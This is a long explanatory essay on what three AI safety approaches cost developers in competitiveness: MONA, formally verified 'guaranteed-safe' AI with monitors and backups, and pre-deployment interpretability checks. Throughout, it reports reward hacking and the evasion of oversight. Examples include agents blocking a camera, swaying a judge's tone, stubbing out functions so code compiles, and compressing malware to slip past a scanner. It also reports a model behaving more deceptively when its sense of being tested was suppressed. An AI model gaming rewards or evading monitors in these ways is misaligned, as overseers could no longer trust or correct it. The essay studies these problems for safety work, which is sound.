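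The researchers calculated the best behaviour for planning horizons from 1 to 50 moves instead of training a neural network. The approval for each position equalled the reward that a simulated expert, which delivers one box and stops, could expect to earn from there, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one move ahead did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where cheating took few moves.

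The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less competent overseer. The agent now needed a longer horizon to do the job well, because it had to plan for itself to make up for the errors. The horizon at which it started to cheat barely changed, since that depends on how many moves cheating takes. Poor approval therefore narrows the range of safe and useful horizons. Lindner gave roughly 5 to 15 moves as an example of such a range, and said the noise had done much less harm than he expected. He also called random noise a fairly benign kind of error. An overseer with a consistent bias towards actions that prepare for cheating would be more dangerous.

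A developer can lengthen the horizon safely only if cheating takes many steps. In a modified puzzle where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without cheating. In real work, nobody knows how many steps the shortest cheat takes, so a developer has to guess low, and guessing lower than necessary may reduce performance.

A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, though. In one constructed example, an agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it picks the first path and ends with 91. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares totals of −9 and 9, picks the second path and ends with −91. If it looks three steps ahead, it correctly picks the first path again. Farquhar and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions, but they could not prove a general rule about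 how horizon affects either performance or safety.

### When approval depends on results

How the overseer judges actions affects competitiveness as much as the horizon does. Farquhar and colleagues list six options in a table, where each successive option generally lets the agent earn more measured reward but makes it less safe.

| How the overseer decides what to approve | What the agent can still exploit |
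|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | Very little, but it can't learn plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Errors in the overseer's judgement |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Results that the predictors foresee without saying how the agent will get them |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | Hints that lead the overseer to complete a cheat unknowingly |
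| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any cheat that the simulator reproduces |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the result | Everything that ordinary RL could |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. To test an option that depends on results, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary and used the outcome as approval for the summary. Cheating returned, even though training was still myopic. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy towards the answer that nationality predicted.

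This finding means a MONA developer can't use the cheapest source of approval, the automatic step labels that Jia and colleagues described, because those labels come from results. The developer instead has to pay for human or AI judges to predict which actions will help.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a similar problem in 2020, well before MONA. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI that is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it because they expect the finished book to sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Although the training is short-sighted, the overseer's approval rewards the AI for starting a bad long-term plan.

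Lindner accepted that such a plan could be the best one under MONA's rewards, but argued that training was much less likely to find it, because each small step towards it would have to look better to the overseer than honest work. Filan replied that this isn't always so. If a slightly intoxicating chemical made an overseer a little more approving, an AI that designs chemicals could reach such a plan by small steps, each of which the overseer rewards.

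They agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees an action's good result but not the cheating behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the result won't reward the action, and one who foresees both will disapprove of it. Lindner thought overseers would rarely foresee only the result when they imagine the consequences for themselves, but would be more likely to do so with a prediction market. If he is right, a developer can make MONA safer by using approvers with ordinary foresight, but the agent will then miss good plans that only better forecasters would recognise.

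### What the agent gives up

Farquhar and colleagues don't quantify the loss in competitiveness. They write that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition", because ordinary RL maximises the total reward and MONA doesn't. They also prove that MONA finds the best possible behaviour if the overseer's approval reflects what the best possible agent would achieve after each action. If the approval reflects what a human expert would achieve, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

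An example from the board game Go shows how MONA can improve on an expert and still fall short of ordinary RL. Suppose an overseer thinks she would win 50% of games after the usual move and 55% after an unusual one she wouldn't have thought of. MONA teaches the agent the unusual move. A third move would win 80% of games if brilliant play followed, but only 30% if she had to continue herself, so MONA gives it the lowest reward. Blocking the camera likewise earns no approval because the overseer wouldn't go on to exploit it.

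The researchers' example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to learn such a move. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was the best illustration, since Lee took it seriously when he saw it and commentators soon began to understand it. Some openings that Go programs discovered are harder to appreciate, but Filan thought that looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, was often enough.

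He suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed its overseer. Lindner liked the idea. He expected that such a program would never learn some exceptional moves but might still become significantly superhuman, because people judge ideas much better than they invent them. He said he often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he could not have come up with it himself. The Go experiment would measure the loss in competitiveness in a clear unit, playing strength, but it would not show MONA's benefit, because a game with a perfectly defined winner has no reward hacking to prevent.

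### Step length and the price of approval

The performance a developer gives up depends mainly on the length of a step, which can be a mouse click, an hour's work or a whole project. With very long steps MONA becomes ordinary RL on results, and with very short ones the agent depends on the overseer for nearly all its foresight. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For example, a developer might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that for strongly superhuman systems the safe step may be short, and that nobody knows how much performance would be lost.

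Shorter steps also need more judgements. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 10,000 practice runs of eight hours each, and each judgement takes six minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, or $10. Under these assumed figures, each additional judgement per run would add $100,000 to the cost of training.

| When the overseer judges | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 10,000 | $100,000 |
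| Every hour | 80,000 | $800,000 |
| Every ten minutes | 480,000 | $4.8 million |

AI judges would cost far less, though the agent might learn to fool them. Christiano's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, describes another way to save labour. The system takes 99% of the actions that a first learner proposes without any review. For the other 1%, a second learner may challenge the action, and a person scores it only if it is challenged. In the example above, hourly judging would then need at most 800 scores, or $8,000. The learners should behave as if every action would be scored, but with so few scores they would probably need many more practice runs.

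MONA also saves some computing, because training doesn't have to carry rewards back through a long task. When Filan asked whether MONA therefore used fewer resources overall, Lindner thought the approval would probably take more resources than this saved. He added that in some experiments MONA agents found good first steps sooner and then explored from there, so they learned more from the same data.

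### What follow-up work has measured

The main published extension of the MONA work is a paper by Heath, an independent researcher, who reanalysed results that the DeepMind team had released from a neural-network version of the camera puzzle. The ordinary RL agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm what the team reported, but they come from the team's own training runs.

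Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, as any real developer would have to. One small model predicted how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour, and another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never cheated but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

Heath attributes his best agent's failures mainly to its short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% therefore doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using realistic approval. The zero rate of cheating isn't strong evidence of safety either, because an agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. The second model also had to learn what cheating looks like, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that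 the overseer doesn't need to know.

Nobody appears to have measured MONA's cost on long agentic tasks. The language-model experiments had two steps each, and the longer experiments used a gridworld. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had wanted realistic demonstrations but couldn't produce them because language models at the time explored too poorly for RL to work on many-step tasks. He expected this to be much easier by the time they spoke. The team also tried a more complex setting, in which two AI bidders could have colluded over a series of auctions. Ordinary RL never settled into collusion, so it and MONA ended with the same bidding strategy, and the experiment couldn't show a benefit.

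When they published MONA, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with it, because those systems could do only limited harm. They recommended more monitoring first, and fixing reward hacks as they appear. This burdens a developer less than MONA but may stop working. For example, an agent trained to make money might start sending ransomware, which a scanner would catch. If the developer then used ordinary RL to penalize the agent for triggering the scanner, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it.

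Agents have since become much more capable, as the Bun port showed, which weakens the original reason for waiting. Lindner thinks MONA could be good enough to automate AI safety research, though he doesn't claim it could match the best that ordinary RL might produce. Leike was willing to accept a very high tax for automating safety research. A company could train its research agents with MONA and its commercial agents with ordinary RL, without losing any customers.

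## Guaranteed-safe AI with formal verifiers

MONA removes one reason for an agent to cheat but provides no proof that the agent is safe. With guaranteed-safe AI, developers may train the system however they like, but it may act only if a mathematical argument shows that the chance of unacceptable harm is below an agreed limit. This makes the system less competitive because developers have to produce that argument, and because the system has to forgo useful actions that nobody can prove safe.

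Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Bengio, defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Theory can add to what testing provides, as it did with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but fewer than 0.4% per decade have failed since engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding of them.

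### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee requires a world model that describes how the environment responds to the system's actions, a safety specification that states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof or bound showing that the system meets the specification. The world model allows a proof to cover the effects of the system's outputs and not just the outputs themselves. Because the proof applies to the model rather than to the real environment, the model has to include every effect that matters to the specification and should err on the side of caution.

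Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building each component by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked. Each component has its own scale, so level 4 for one isn't equivalent to level 4 for another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
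| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models from scientists | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | Standard tests that allow comparisons between systems |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Formal rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proven consistent with the laws of physics | Formal rules in which neural networks define human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
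| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules that cover safety comprehensively | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures are most likely |
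| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as giving strong guarantees. One system can mix levels, for example by modelling its own sensors precisely and the people around it loosely.

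### A battery on an island grid

Suppose an AI controls a large battery on an island's electricity grid. It makes money by charging when power is cheap, and charging lowers the grid's frequency. The numbers here are invented and a real grid is far more complicated, but a real project would follow the same steps.

The engineers start with the world model. They find that 90% of any deviation from 50 hertz remains a second later, and that changes in demand move the frequency by at most 0.05 hertz a second. They don't try to predict what customers will do, because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible to build. Instead, they allow for every change up to the limit, and the verifier has to show that the grid stays safe under all of them. If x is the deviation, c the amount by which charging lowers the frequency, and w the change in demand, the model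 is:

next x = 0.9x − c + w, with w between −0.05 and 0.05

The safety specification requires the deviation x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier first shows that leaving the battery idle is safe. From the edge of the range, the deviation shrinks to 0.45, and the worst change in demand brings it back to exactly 0.5, so a grid that starts inside the range never leaves it.

Any other action is now easy to check. Charging for one second is safe if the frequency would still be in the range after the worst change in demand, because the battery can then safely go idle. At 49.6 hertz, x is −0.4. Without charging, x would shrink to −0.36, and the worst change in demand would then take it to −0.41. Charging can therefore lower the frequency by at most 0.09 hertz before x reaches the limit of −0.5. If the AI proposes charging that would lower it by 0.10 hertz, the verifier rejects the action,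 and the battery has to charge a tenth less in that second.

An unrestricted AI would learn that the worst changes in demand are rare and would charge more. Its advantage grows with the uncertainty in the world model, as the table shows.

| Largest change in demand, in hertz | Most the battery may charge at 49.6 hertz | Correction the backup must be able to make |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | none |
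| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.14 | none | 0.09 |

Once demand can change by more than 0.05, an idle battery is no longer safe at the edge of the range. The operator then has to hold in reserve some energy it could otherwise have sold.

On a real grid, the AI would probably be a neural network. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, that proving such a network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She proposes neural certificates as an alternative, in which engineers train a second network to assign each state of the grid a number that should always fall while the controller is working. If it does, the grid must settle. In the battery example with steady demand, the square of x would work as this number, since it shrinks to 81% of its value every second. Finding such a function is hard but checking it is much easier,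 and any state where the check fails becomes an example for the next round of training.

If the engineers can't find a certificate either, they can stop trying to prove anything about the AI itself. Instead, they add a monitor and a simple backup controller and prove that the combination is safe. In the example, the backup leaves the battery idle, and the monitor switches to it whenever the AI proposes an unsafe action. The monitor also checks for signs that the world model is wrong. If demand moves the frequency by 0.07 hertz in a second, the original proof no longer applies, and a more cautious backup with weaker assumptions takes over. Switching the AI off without a backup could be dangerous, as it would be in a moving self-driving car. If the engineers can't prove any backup safe, the operator keeps the old control system and doesn't let the AI run the battery.

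A proof of safety is only as reliable as the model it is based on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With one decision a second and an ε of one in a million, this bound is 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. The grid won't necessarily fail within the year, since many errors in the model are harmless, but the guarantee is worthless by then. A 99% guarantee for a year would need an ε of about one in three billion. One remedy is to approve the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

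### The bill for seL4

Among large formal proofs, the one for seL4 has the best-documented labor requirements. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, reports about 25 person-years of work on 8,700 lines of C code, of which it verified 7,500. People wrote the 200,000-line proof, and a computer checked it.

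| Part of the work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Specification of what the kernel should do | 4 person-months |
| Design, prototype and C code | 2.2 person-years |
| Tools and libraries that later projects can reuse | 9 person-years |
| Proof that the code meets the specification | 11 person-years |
| The same proof for another, similar kernel (estimate) | 6 person-years |

Whether verification looks expensive depends on the baseline. The team's blog post *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of the whole kernel at about $3.5 million, or less than $400 per line, excluding the reusable tools. Pistachio, a similar kernel built without verification, cost between a third and a half as much, so a company that would otherwise ship ordinary code would pay two to three times as much for a verified version. But the team also cites an industry rule of thumb of $10,000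 per line for software certified to a demanding security standard. At that rate the kernel would have cost $87 million, so a company that needs certified software would save a great deal by using a proof.

Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with program size, so the price per line would probably be higher for a larger program. Even at $400 per line, the 535,496 lines of the original Bun would cost $214 million. Sumner's AI agents translated the program for about $165,000 in computing, but did not produce a proof.

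Most of the labour went into finding the proofs. The team had to show that more than 150 statements about the kernel remain true whatever the kernel does, for example that no reference it might use points to the wrong kind of object. Checking a finished proof takes little work by comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof of any length, so nobody has to read the proof.

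Writing the specification took little time, but mistakes in it can invalidate the rest of the work. The team changed it about 300 times during the first stage of the proof, and about half of all the changes at that stage related to mistakes in the design. A specification can also leave something out. Klein and colleagues later proved in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that seL4 stops programs from learning one another's secrets, but the theorem barely covers timing channels, where a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes. Users have to deal with those in some other way.

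The world model for a kernel describes only how the C language and the processor behave. Physical settings can require much more groundwork before modelling begins. A team funded by the British programme to study drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before it could decide which problems to model. Engineers already have good models of aircraft and some other machines, so the effort needed to build a world model depends heavily on the domain.

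Verification did not make seL4 slow. The kernel took 224 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, about 9% more than the 206 cycles a similar kernel took using hand-written assembly code, although the team had not yet verified the faster path that it measured. In the 1970s, another kernel project reported that changes made to allow verification had slowed its kernel tenfold. A 9% performance loss is small for a kernel, but kernels don't have to turn down profitable actions as the battery does.

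### Paying again after every change

Frontier companies replace their models often, so the cost of verifying the next version matters more to them than the cost of the first proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verifying later versions could cost much less once good specifications and efficient proof methods exist. A large set of safety tests, by contrast, has to be run and paid for again with each new system, which gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly.

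Some of seL4's history supports them. The proof about secrets took 3.4 person-years because it built on the existing proof, and Klein and colleagues estimate that proving it directly about the C code would have taken at least 20. Small, local changes to the code also took little effort to verify again. But a feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel.

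Retraining a neural network can change all of its parameters, so a proof about the network might have to start again each time. A monitor and backup avoid this because the proof doesn't depend on the AI. The battery's operator could install a new model every month without any new verification. The savings that Dalrymple and colleagues expect are therefore most plausible where a fixed, verified component controls which of the AI's actions take effect.

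Verification also takes calendar time. The proof about secrets took 21 months. If compute for frontier training keeps growing fivefold each year, a developer that waited 21 months before releasing a model would face rivals using about 17 times as much compute.

### What AI-written proofs would save

AI can already prove many theorems that people have stated and proved before. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) reports that the share of theorems in a large mathematical library that AI could prove rose from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. Proving a new program correct also requires working out which statements about it to prove, and that step took most of the effort on seL4.

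The newest evidence on software comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. In October 2026, the start-up Harmonic said its AI system Aristotle could now verify C programs and chip designs. Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that the American fusion laboratory DIII-D said Aristotle had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. If that is typical, Aristotle saves a great deal of human labour. The announcement did not include a success rate, a cost per proof, or an explanation of what Aristotle had proved about the reactor software.

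AI-written proofs have a safety advantage over AI-written code that only has to pass tests. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that a proof checker is much harder to reward-hack, because the AI must show that its code is correct in all cases, not only the tested ones. Sumner's agents got code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders, which a checker with a good specification would have rejected. But if the specification were weak, an agent could still satisfy it without doing the work.

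Reducing the work needed for proofs wouldn't necessarily make verified software competitive, because AI also reduces the work needed for ordinary software. The seL4 team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take 8 person-years, 2 for the kernel and 6 for the proof. An ordinary kernel would take 4 person-years, according to a standard formula.

| What AI makes ten times cheaper | Verified kernel | Ordinary kernel | Ratio |
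|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.0 person-years | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Proofs only | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| All the work | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| All the work except the specification | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.75 |

In the last row, people still spend four months writing the specification, which becomes about 30% of the total. This may be the most realistic row, since Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep people in charge of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete. Ammann also expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Still, the difference in the last row is only 0.7 person-years, compared with 4 in the first, and many buyers would accept that for a much more secure kernel.

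AI could also write world models as programs that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues think the main difficulty would be making those models accurate enough. AI-written proofs reduce seL4's largest cost, along with the cost of repairing proofs after changes. They help much less when a system's main expense is finding out how the world works, and they don't reduce the income the battery loses when the verifier refuses an action.

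### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing the British programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million. Dalrymple directed it until Ammann took over. Its original aims were much like those of the 2024 paper. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. It planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, and to fund applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

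ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple, who had to decide how to spend the money, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without ARIA's help. Before the cancellation, he had thought that probably no applicant would succeed. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

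The programme then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, though existing physical projects could run to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than as a general chatbot. The plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did make it available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

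In September 2026, ARIA opened a rolling call for teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now spends mainly on using AI to build secure software and much less on proving that AI systems are safe. This change suggests that the people running the programme no longer expect AI companies to accept a gatekeeper in time. It isn't evidence that the method fails, since ARIA says it still believes in the original vision.

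### Whether anyone can specify harm

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove something false, and people can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose going beyond a gatekeeper for each AI, with computer chips that won't run any program without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesisers and drones that won't operate without one.

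This plan has a competitiveness cost, which the paper mentions only briefly. According to the paper, the powerful systems people eventually deploy probably won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary code with proofs attached. But the paper also acknowledges that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to program. Unless the code keeps most of that ability, the verified system will be much weaker than the neural network it replaces.

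Critics such as Andrew Dickson stress the limits of formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. They give three replies to the wider worry that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI able to carry out a complicated plan to seize power would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit.

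The first answer is sound, but as the battery shows, greater uncertainty means forbidding more actions. The second is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs to understand only one route to its goal, whereas a verifier has to cover all of them. The third is correct about assumptions, but a developer who relies on monitoring and testing can reduce the risk without modelling every effect of the system.

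Bengio now raises a similar objection about specifications. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the dominant approach to safe-by-design AI needs a formula that equals 1 if an event is harmful and 0 otherwise. He called this "essentially impossible" in domains that involve people and society. Scientist AI uses a probabilistic bound and doesn't need such a formula.

This is only a partial break with the 2024 paper. Bengio and his co-authors had already written that "harm" is a vague term with disputed cases, and their definition of a guarantee included estimated bounds as well as complete proofs. They also listed Bengio's research as one example of the approach. The change is in his confidence in the more demanding versions, such as a specification that covers safety comprehensively.

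The other authors offered two replies to this problem in 2024. The first is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. The second is that more capable AI should make the problem easier by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. In her 2026 plan, Ammann similarly hopes that tools will show people the hidden assumptions and awkward cases in a specification before they approve it. But for climate, epidemic and economic models, she suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. That would be useful to scientists, but it wouldn't guarantee that an action is safe.

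### Which domains could afford it

Proofs look worth the effort for software whose safety depends little on people's judgement. Requirements such as "nobody may log in without valid credentials" or "a message must reach its recipient unchanged" are easy to state. The world model is small, AI can probably take over much of the proof work, and a failure does enough damage to justify the work that remains. Dalrymple's favourite candidate in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. There is also good evidence that verification works in practice. In a US military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

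Code translation is also a promising case, because the old program provides much of the specification. The verifier has to show that the new version does the same thing as the old one, which is harder when the two programs are structured differently. Such a proof would catch the kind of error that caused most of the known regressions in the Bun port.

The loss in competitiveness should also be acceptable for machines that have well-understood physics, a few safety limits (such as battery limits) and a simple backup. This is less certain for grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. ARIA thinks AI could bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in such domains, but it cancelled the funding round that would have tested more of them. In some of these fields, the AI could recommend an action and attach a proof, and a person would then act on it. This would still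 involve the delays of tool AI, but the person could review the recommendation much faster.

The 2024 paper's more ambitious examples include a household robot that never harms anyone and a medical adviser with a model of the human body. Nobody has a credible estimate of what these would cost, because the expensive parts are the world model and the specification, and cheaper proofs barely reduce the cost of either. A general-purpose assistant is even harder to guarantee safe, since it can influence almost anything through the people it talks to. A full guarantee for the products that frontier companies now sell would mean either blocking most of what customers pay for or accepting a specification too weak to rule out the harms that matter.

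## Requiring interpretability checks before deployment

A company that can't prove a general-purpose model safe can still examine its internals before selling it. Interpretability methods analyze a model's internal computations to work out what it represents and why it acts as it does. Under an interpretability gate, a developer may train a model however it likes, but may not release it until researchers have examined its internals and no disqualifying findings remain.

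Interpretability checks examine a model's internals because a deceptive model might pass every behavioural test. Requiring these checks before deployment doesn't change the finished model's abilities, so developers lose competitiveness through the work of examining the model and the delay in releasing it. They lose much more if they also have to build the model differently to make it interpretable.

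### Amodei's brain scan and current practice

The best-known proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants researchers to be able to give a finished model a "brain scan" that would probably reveal any tendency to lie or seek power, and any weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. Developers would scan the model, correct the problems with further training and scan it again. He expected such tests to become a key part of releasing Anthropic's most capable models, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But he opposed making the scans compulsory at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do.

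Amodei has since backed legislation on testing frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November 2026 proposal would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model. It would also require tests covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A testing agency could examine a model's internals to judge the loss-of-control risk, but the proposal as Diario TI describes it doesn't require this.

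Anthropic already examines its models' internals before release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model in February 2026, describes comparing the internals of different models and suppressing the model's representation of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that Anthropic used in the same audit, which revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

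These examinations inform Anthropic's decisions but do not settle them. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026. A strict gate would have required a rule, written in advance, for whether such a finding should block release. Anthropic instead weighs the finding with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the whole alignment assessment to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies on that report to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low.

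### Researcher hours

The labour needed depends on how much of the model researchers try to understand. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team planted a flaw in a model, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He doesn't say how many hours they took, and those hours would be a poor guide to the labour a pre-deployment check would need, because the teams could stop once they had found the flaw. Researchers examining a new model don't know whether there is anything to find, so someone has to decide how long they should search.

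*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports how long a much smaller job took. The researchers trained small models on Python code at OpenAI and traced circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out one behaviour, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After a program had removed most of the irrelevant parts, they spent roughly a day on each of three circuits, removing leftovers by hand and running experiments to check that each part did what they thought it did.

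A day per circuit is optimistic for a commercial model. The researchers chose the three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and had designed the models to be readable. In ordinary models of similar ability, circuits for the same kind of task were about 16 times as large. Amodei expects a large model to contain millions of circuits. The table assumes a day per circuit, $100 an hour, and a team of 50 researchers who work 250 days a year.

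| Circuits traced | Labour cost | Time for 50 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $80,000 | 2 days |
| 10,000 | $8 million | 10 months |
| 1 million | $800 million | 80 years |

Time limits interpretability checks more than money does. Tracing 10,000 circuits would cost less than 2% of OpenAI's estimated spending on final training runs in 2024, but it would take ten months, which is longer than a company could wait. The company therefore has to examine a small sample or have AI do most of the work.

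Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the second option on a benchmark where AI agents investigate a model that researchers deliberately misaligned. Agents with the new interpretability tool outperformed the baselines, and some succeeded even without seeing the model's training data. This could save a lot of labour, though the benchmark, like Anthropic's exercise, starts with a flawed model.

### Computing

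Researchers usually can't interpret a model one neuron at a time, because most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features match concepts people recognise. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

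Checking more of a model takes more computing power. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer of one version of the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the system card. Covering every layer in five versions of a 100-layer model would take 500 autoencoders.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, use much larger networks. One network, the verbaliser, turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and another, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the pattern from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information scores badly. Because both networks start as copies of the model under examination, the tool needs more compute as models grow.

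If training each copy took 1% of the compute in a $500 million training run, the pair would cost $10 million. A new pair for each of five versions would cost $50 million, about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The 1% per copy is an assumption, but the cost would have to be many times higher to change a large company's decision. It might matter much more to a smaller developer that builds on someone else's model, because its own training costs so little.

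Other tools need far less computing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which lets researchers read off the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses a single linear map for each layer and doesn't require training a second language model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains an even simpler tool, the linear probe. Researchers show a model many texts about cats, average the activity of its neurons, and use the result as the direction for "cat". If the direction for a three-neuron model is (0.8, 0, 0.35) and a new text produces activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.70, a strong sign that the text is about cats. This takes almost no computing, but researchers have to decide in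 advance which concept to look for.

### Calendar delay

For a frontier company, the wait could easily cost more than the researchers and computing together. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines the results of many benchmarks, rises by about 14 to 15 points a year, or 1.2 points a month. According to Epoch AI's figures, the median time that a model stays at the top is about seven weeks. If a company finished a model that would take the lead and then held it back for eight weeks, the best score would typically rise by 2.2 points, and a rival would probably overtake the model before any customer could use it.

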